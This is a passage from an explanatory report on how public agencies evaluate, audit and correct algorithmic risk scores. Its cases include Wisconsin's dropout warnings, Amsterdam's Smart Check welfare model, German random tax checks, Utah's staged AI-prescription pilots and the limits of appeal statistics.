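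*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using data on about 215,000 pupils in four year groups. The labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 percent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate risk and under 70 percent of those labelled high risk. These results are more encouraging than those of the Fragile Families Challenge, though sorting pupils into three broad groups is easier than predicting each child's grades.

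The scores were badly calibrated, because pupils graduated more often than predicted. This affected the ranking because the size of the error differed between groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, white pupils had scores of around 35 percent and other pupils had scores closer to 60 percent. A school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached these white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to need help.

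To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line would probably be due to how schools responded to the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the line between low and moderate risk, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

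The data are consistent both with an effect of 5 points, which would be well worth having, and with no effect. The method also misses any benefit that didn't depend on the label, such as when a counsellor looked at the score itself. But randomised trials of similar systems have been disappointing too. In one trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades didn't change.

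One likely reason is that labelling pupils high-risk doesn't by itself help them learn. About two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year, and the state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. If schools have no effective help to offer, more accurate scores or a longer list of pupils won't raise graduation rates.

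Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. Of the 11 percent of pupils that each model ranked as most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time with the full data and 68 percent with only the school and district data. If help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, it would do as much good in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts was also "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a school. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

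This argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. The individual model is clearly better by the measure in the German study, because it would find roughly 43 percent of the pupils who don't graduate on time, while the other model would find about 35 percent. Targeting schools also overlooks a struggling pupil in a good school, although staff there may have more time to notice. The researchers warn against applying the result to places without Wisconsin's sharp divide between rich and poor districts.

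### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to improve its welfare model, Smart Check, and then stopped using it. The city wanted the model to replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since applicants who get too much money have to pay it back. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

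Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the care Amsterdam took in building its model. The city chose a machine-learning model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The 15 inputs included a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

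In the first test, investigators rechecked flagged applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same percentage of applicants in each group, but it wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7 percent of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The bias went the other way when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40 percent for Dutch citizens and 33 percent for non-citizens.

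The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics more common among migrants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged both groups at nearly the same rate, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

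The city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, had already asked the city to stop. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city still ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023.

In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also reversed. Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still says that the model can pick out applications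 worth investigating better than staff can.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model, and he had a reasonable case. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags. If the model ranked applications at all well, the remaining flags would also have been more accurate, so the pilot doesn't rule out that the model was better than caseworkers. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so part of the gap between women and men could also have been chance.

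The reversal of the bias is harder to dismiss, because the developers had fixed the bias they measured in one set of applications and a different one appeared in the next. They couldn't tell whether another round of corrections would last, and finding out would have exposed real applicants to any remaining bias. Stopping was defensible, and the city could do so early because it had tested the model on a small scale and measured errors by group.

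### The case against predicting people's futures

Some critics think agencies should rarely get as far as a pilot. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to **predictive optimization**, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers dropout scores and machine-learning scores used for bail. It excludes fixed formulas such as Robodebt's and, strictly speaking, Smart Check, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained a problem.

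The paper raises seven objections to developers' promises that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Four are familiar: models often predict a proxy for the outcome of interest, the people they assess differ from those in the training data, many life outcomes are hard to predict, and no technical adjustment can equalise every kind of error between groups with different base rates.

The other three objections concern what happens after the prediction. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A pupil might be very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that. People may also change their behavior in response to the score. American officials once considered allocating kidneys partly by how long patients were expected to live after a transplant, but this would have rewarded patients for letting their kidneys fail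 while young. Finally, giving people a real chance to challenge a decision takes staff and time, which uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven problems in eight systems, including the Allegheny child-protection tool, and report at least some evidence of every problem in every system. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate and that developers and agencies should have to justify them. They set a higher bar when a government uses the system, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

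For more than half of the 56 combinations of system and problem, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, which "Against Predictive Optimization" attributes partly to developers' secrecy. A bigger difficulty is that a system can have all seven problems and still do more good than harm. The Allegheny tool has some version of each problem, yet in Grimon and Mills's trial, children did better when child-protection teams could consult a similar score.

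That trial is also the kind of justification Wang and colleagues ask for, so it doesn't refute their view about who should have to provide evidence. Wisconsin ran its warning system for more than a decade without collecting the records needed to justify it.

### Are officials any better without a model?

Officials make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. Amsterdam measured the errors and bias in its caseworkers' decisions before introducing a model, which the Pulitzer Center says agencies rarely do. Investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. Caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch citizens than others.

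When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers screen applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision", because the old process had biases of its own. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has repeatedly postponed it. The city's pilot also provided only a weak comparison between caseworkers and the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center says that a person also reviewed each application.

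Evidence from criminal justice doesn't clearly favour either human judgement or algorithms. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the proprietary score that ProPublica investigated. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant also did about as well as the score, which had access to 137. An agency might reasonably cancel its contract with the vendor on this evidence, but it would have no reason to prefer intuition to the two-fact formula.

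The comparison also depends on the officials' task. In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing a formula's recommendations didn't noticeably improve judges' decisions, whereas child-protection teams did better with a score than without one. An agency therefore can't decide by citing the general failings of people or models. It would have to let both assess the same cases and then investigate a sample of everyone, including people neither had flagged.

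Even that would leave out some of what matters to the person affected. Narayanan, one of the four researchers who made the case against predictive optimization, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) for judging the whole system of decision-making, including whether people get an explanation and can appeal. He adds that bias is easier to measure in a centralised computer system than in the scattered judgements of many officials. A model may therefore look worse than the officials it replaced only because nobody counted the officials' errors.

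### Other ways to use the money

An agency that stops using a model may have options besides returning to unaided judgement. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories, lotteries among qualified people, or enough funding that nobody has to be ranked. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, wondered whether the Smart Check money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.

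An agency could also keep the prediction but use it differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary letter. That would do little harm, so the city could write to many more people, including those whose eligibility was uncertain, and even a mediocre model might be worth using.

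## What procedures find and correct the errors that remain?

An agency that keeps using a model will keep making mistakes, and it won't hear about many of them. To find those, staff have to check some cases that neither they nor the model flagged as doubtful.

### Random audits

In a **random audit**, staff pick cases at random and examine them regardless of their scores. This solves the problem of selective labels, at least for facts that a check can establish.

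The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. Let p be the expected error rate and e the margin of error. To be within that margin 95 times out of 100, an agency needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e².

Estimating an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes a random sample of about 1,825 cases. The total number of claims makes little difference unless it is small. A department with ten million claims needs about 1,825 cases, while a benefits office with 10,000 claims needs about 1,540. Halving the margin to half a point takes about four times as many cases in a large agency.

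Even 1,540 claims is more than the 1,000 the office has staff to check, and checking that many would only narrow the error rate to between 4 and 6 percent, or 400 to 600 overpayments. For the smaller group of claimants with irregular earnings, the margin of error would be more than 3 percentage points.

The office could start by moving 100 of its 1,000 checks from the lower-scoring flagged claims to randomly chosen unflagged ones. It would miss about 27 overpayments that it now catches and find about two others. This net loss of about 25 of the 300 overpayments it now catches matters, but without some checks of this kind the office can't find out about the 200 it misses.

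Staff could also check claims with higher scores more often, selecting one in five of the unflagged claims scored at 5 percent or more and one in 14 of those scored lower. They would then count each overpayment found in the first group as five and each one in the second as 14. At the overpayment rates in the office's calibration table, they would expect to find 26 in the first group and 5 in the second, which gives an estimate of 26 × 5 + 5 × 14 = 200 missed overpayments. A developer who retrains the model on these claims should weight them the same way.

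About 19 of every 20 people in a random audit of all claims will have been paid correctly, so the office should make the check as light as it can. But a check that is too light will miss errors, as happened in Germany.

### Germany's random tax checks

German law requires random checks when tax offices use automated risk assessment. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the rules on fully automated assessment took effect on 1 January 2017. Section 88 of the tax code lets tax offices use automated systems to decide which returns need a closer look. These systems must also pick a "sufficient number" of cases at random for officials to check comprehensively, though the code doesn't define "sufficient". Officials must be able to choose further cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the systems are working.

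*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit court (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), examines what officials did with the random cases. The state uses a filter that applies risk rules to each tax return. If the filter finds nothing suspicious, the computer can issue the assessment without an official reading the return. Otherwise, officials normally follow up only the filter's warnings.

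The state picked 3 percent of cases at random and later reduced this to 2 percent, the level in other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2 percent is about 26,000, easily enough for a precise estimate. But when the auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments, they found that officials had handled 60 percent of them inadequately. Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than the rest, and had tried to establish the facts in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks, such as finding out how far the taxpayer lived from work.

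The 60 percent includes cases where officials hadn't investigated enough, so it isn't the share of taxpayers who paid the wrong amount. The state's tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before new training began and that the work had since improved.

A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because if officials overlook half the errors in the cases they check, a true error rate of 5 percent will look like 2.5 percent however many cases they examine. In Germany the missed errors could also distort reviews of the systems, because the groups representing the federal government and the states relied largely on these random cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted clearer instructions telling officials to ask for the necessary documents, not to ignore small errors and to stop accepting figures merely because they seemed plausible. It also wanted supervisors to take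 part.

Bavaria had a similar problem. Its finance ministry decided against special teams to improve the random checks because it had no evidence from across the states that such teams helped. The Bavarian audit court (ORH) pointed out in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023) that only one state had such teams, so nobody should have expected evidence from several. Bavaria could have tried a team in a few offices and compared the results.

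### What to do first about a doubtful score

A random audit measures errors across many cases, but an official with one doubtful score still has to decide what to do next. The **value of information** is how much better the official can expect to do by finding something out before deciding.

Suppose the benefits office is considering stopping payments. As before, stopping an overpayment gains 1 and wrongly stopping a correct payment loses 19, so the threshold is 95 percent. Even in the highest band only 40 percent of claims are overpaid, so with no further information the office should not stop any payments.

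An employee could phone the claimant and ask for a payslip. Suppose the call confirms 80 percent of real overpayments but also makes 1 percent of correct claims look overpaid. For each claim in the highest band, the chance of rightly stopping a payment is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the chance of wrongly stopping one is 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006. The call is worth 0.32 − 0.006 × 19 = 0.21. Subtracting 0.05 for making the call, about what the office assumed for a needless call, leaves a net value of 0.16.

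| Share of band overpaid | Chance of overpayment if the call seems to confirm it | Value of the call | Value after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 6.5% | 85% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 27.5% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 98% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

In the two lowest bands, the call can't change the decision. Even if it seems to confirm an overpayment, the probability of one stays below 95 percent, so the office still shouldn't stop the payment. The same is true in the highest band if calls mislead staff about 3 percent of correct claims instead of 1 percent, because the probability after an apparent confirmation is then 94.7 percent.

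The office would gain more from its calls if its mistakes did less harm. Suppose it withholds only the disputed part of a payment and can return it within days, so a wrongful action loses 4 instead of 19. If it still recovers as much money, the threshold for acting falls to 80 percent, and a call about a claim in the second-highest band is worth 0.19 instead of 0.08.

Reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects. An office can repay three months of withheld benefits, but the claimant may already have lost their home. It is safer to delay the harm until officials have checked the case. The Department for Work and Pensions used to pause Universal Credit claims flagged by its fraud model while officials investigated them. A senior official told MPs that the department no longer did so routinely, following "feedback from claimants and elected representatives" (*Universal Credit claims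 no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*). Officials could then investigate without routinely making innocent claimants wait for their money.

When a score is doubtful, an official should usually look for more information first. Any action needed in the meantime should be easy to undo, and the official should not do anything that could seriously harm the person until they have had a chance to respond. Robodebt reversed this order by raising debts when people didn't answer.

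Under the German tax code, taxpayers should be able to comment before a decision affects their rights, particularly if the tax office plans to depart significantly from their return in a way that disadvantages them. But offices may skip this step when they issue many decisions at once or use automated systems. Skipping it makes sense when a notice accepts what the taxpayer declared, but it is risky when an automated system changes the figures, because one bad rule can affect thousands of people before the office hears from any of them.

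Sometimes waiting to check a case does more harm than acting first. A child-protection worker may have to remove a child from immediate danger before hearing the parents. Someone who has applied for money to buy food can't wait weeks for a careful inquiry, so the office should consider paying first and checking afterwards.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

An agency can also limit the harm from unknown errors through **staged release**, in which people check all of a system's decisions at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a year-long pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

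| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95 percent of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

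Suppose the first 100 prescriptions are all correct. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. So an error-free run of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in an error-free run gives the approximate upper limit, which is 0.6 percent after 500 cases and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

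The small early stages of a pilot are poor at detecting rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients, and a 61 percent chance among the first 500. The pilot's designers could reasonably accept that risk for acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill.

With so few cases, the system could also easily meet the agreement target by luck. A system that agrees with physicians 93 percent of the time in the long run would still have about a 29 percent chance of agreeing in at least 95 of 100 cases. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter targets for another pilot, requiring over 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99 percent on the next 1,000.

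Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems when the physician has already seen the AI's proposal, because a physician who would have prescribed something else might approve it if it looks acceptable. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. A better test would be to ask outside physicians to write their own prescriptions for some patients before they see the AI's.

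Utah has already had to improve the rules of an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that reviewers assess each disagreement between the AI and a physician for risk. The risk assessment is a sensible addition because two systems can agree with physicians equally often while one makes far more dangerous mistakes.

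Under the original rules, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, many renewals of one common medicine could have led to lighter review of medicines the AI had hardly handled.

Utah also tries to give companies reasons not to hide problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to people. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

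### Stopping rules

If a company misses one of Utah's benchmarks, it can't move to the next stage. The state can also end a pilot at any time, but that leaves officials to decide under pressure which results are bad enough to end it. A **stopping rule** is a commitment, made before launch, to suspend a system if it produces a particular result.

Suppose the benefits office gets a better model and stops payments on claims scored at 95 percent or more. It expects no more than 5 percent of these decisions to be wrong. It could fully investigate the first 60 and suspend the system as soon as it finds a seventh mistake. The office would then have a 3 percent chance of suspending the system needlessly if 5 percent of the decisions are wrong, and a 97 percent chance of suspending it if 20 percent are wrong.

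A number like this is much easier to agree on before anyone has seen the results. If Amsterdam had agreed on one before its welfare pilot, the city and the pilot's manager could have used the results to settle whether to continue.

Some faults show up in the inputs long before anyone knows the outcomes. If Allegheny County had investigated whenever the share of families with no recorded history rose by more than a set amount in a month, it might have found the false zeros in its child-protection tool much sooner.

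### Britain's live test

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks Universal Credit claims that are already being paid through a programme called Targeted Case Review. DWP says the checks are meant to find changes that claimants haven't reported and correct their claims, and are not fraud investigations. By official estimates, the programme saved £581 million over the three years to March 2025, 11 percent more than expected. In 2026 DWP tested a machine-learning model on live claims to select which to review.

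Total savings are a poor measure of how well a model picks Universal Credit claims for review. About 9.7 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25 was overpaid, so reviewers would find many errors even if they picked claims at random. A better test would mix the model's choices with random ones, have the same reviewers check both without knowing which are which, and compare the results. It should also count underpayments, because a model judged only by savings could do well while ignoring people who are owed money.

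A test should also measure what a review is like for the claimant. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They call their work the first empirical study of a scheme that will affect millions of people in the coming years. If a claimant gives up because they can't find the documents, the department shouldn't record this as an error that the model found.

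### Notices

The person affected can often spot a mistake faster than an auditor, but only if they know what to look for. A good notice would state that a model helped select the claim, which facts the model used and what the model's score led to. It would also state whether payments will continue and how to correct a wrong fact. Someone who sees that the office recorded an April wage under March can report it immediately, without understanding the model.

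The notice could also include the model's track record. If the benefits office told people in its highest band that 40 percent of claims selected this way last year were overpaid, they would know that the letter wasn't a finding against them, and staff would be reminded of this too.

DWP's public record describes the Advances model as a "supervised machine learning classifier" and names the team responsible, but claimants can't tell from it whether the model picked their own request. DWP could keep hiding this from its employees during the check, then tell claimants in the letter afterwards.

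Agencies worry that people will use this information to avoid checks. The German tax code forbids publishing details of risk systems if that could endanger uniform and lawful tax collection. The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep thresholds and weights secret, but it rarely justifies withholding the facts an agency holds about someone from that person. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, argues in a statement quoted by Trendall that departments should be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning to win public confidence.

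### Records of overrides

When an official overrides a score, the agency should record the score, the decision and a short reason, then check some of these cases to see whether the official or the score was right. The agency can learn little from the number of overrides alone. Officials may almost never override the model because it is very accurate, or because they have stopped thinking about the cases.

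Suppose the benefits office's staff dismiss 250 of the 1,000 flagged claims without investigating them, and the office later checks a random 100 of those. If it finds about 30 overpayments, the staff did no better than random selection, because 30 percent of all flagged claims are overpaid. If it finds only eight, the staff probably used information the model lacks, and the office may be able to identify that information from their written reasons.

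The office could also ask officials for reasons in a random sample of cases where they followed the score, so that they don't agree with it just to avoid the paperwork.

Tax officials in Rhineland-Palatinate often changed the figures in a return without marking the change. The auditors also found that staff had recorded taxpayers' original figures incorrectly in almost 40 percent of the cases examined. To improve the filter, the state needed to compare what taxpayers had declared with what officials had corrected, but it couldn't do so reliably with these records.

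### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Appeals come only from people who know about a decision, think it is wrong and have the time and confidence to challenge it. Agencies still often cite appeal figures as evidence that a system works, because they already have the data.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong. Suppose the benefits office stopped all 200 payments in its highest band, and 120 of those decisions were wrong. If 30 of the 120 people wrongly cut off appeal and 24 win, the office will have reversed 12 percent of its decisions, although 60 percent were wrong. The success rate of appeals is no better as a guide, because it also depends on how many of the 80 people who really were overpaid appeal. If four of those 80 people appeal and lose, the success rate is 71 percent, but if 40 do, it is 34 percent, even though the office made the same 120 mistakes.

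In Germany, more than 70 percent of objections to tax decisions have historically succeeded, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. That figure covers only the decisions people disputed, and an objection can succeed because the taxpayer sends a receipt the office had never seen, so it doesn't show that most tax assessments are wrong. It also includes objections to assessments made after a tax audit, which succeed much less often but which nobody tracks separately.

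The people who would benefit most from an appeal may be the least able to make one. Illness may have kept some older Australians from challenging their aged-care class, and people in Michigan who never saw MiDAS's questions may not have known there was anything to dispute.

Such differences can also hide unfairness between groups. The benefits office wrongly flags 455 people with irregular earnings and 245 with steady ones. If 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second complain, the office will receive about 46 complaints from people with irregular earnings and 74 from people with steady ones. Someone who looked only at the complaints would conclude that the model wrongly flags more people with steady earnings, when the opposite is true. The office will also hear nothing from the people who received the 200 overpayments it missed.

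Appeals are much more useful for finding the causes of errors than for estimating how common they are. If one claimant wins because an employer reported wages under the wrong month, staff should check the claims of everyone else who works for that employer and correct any errors without waiting for them to appeal.
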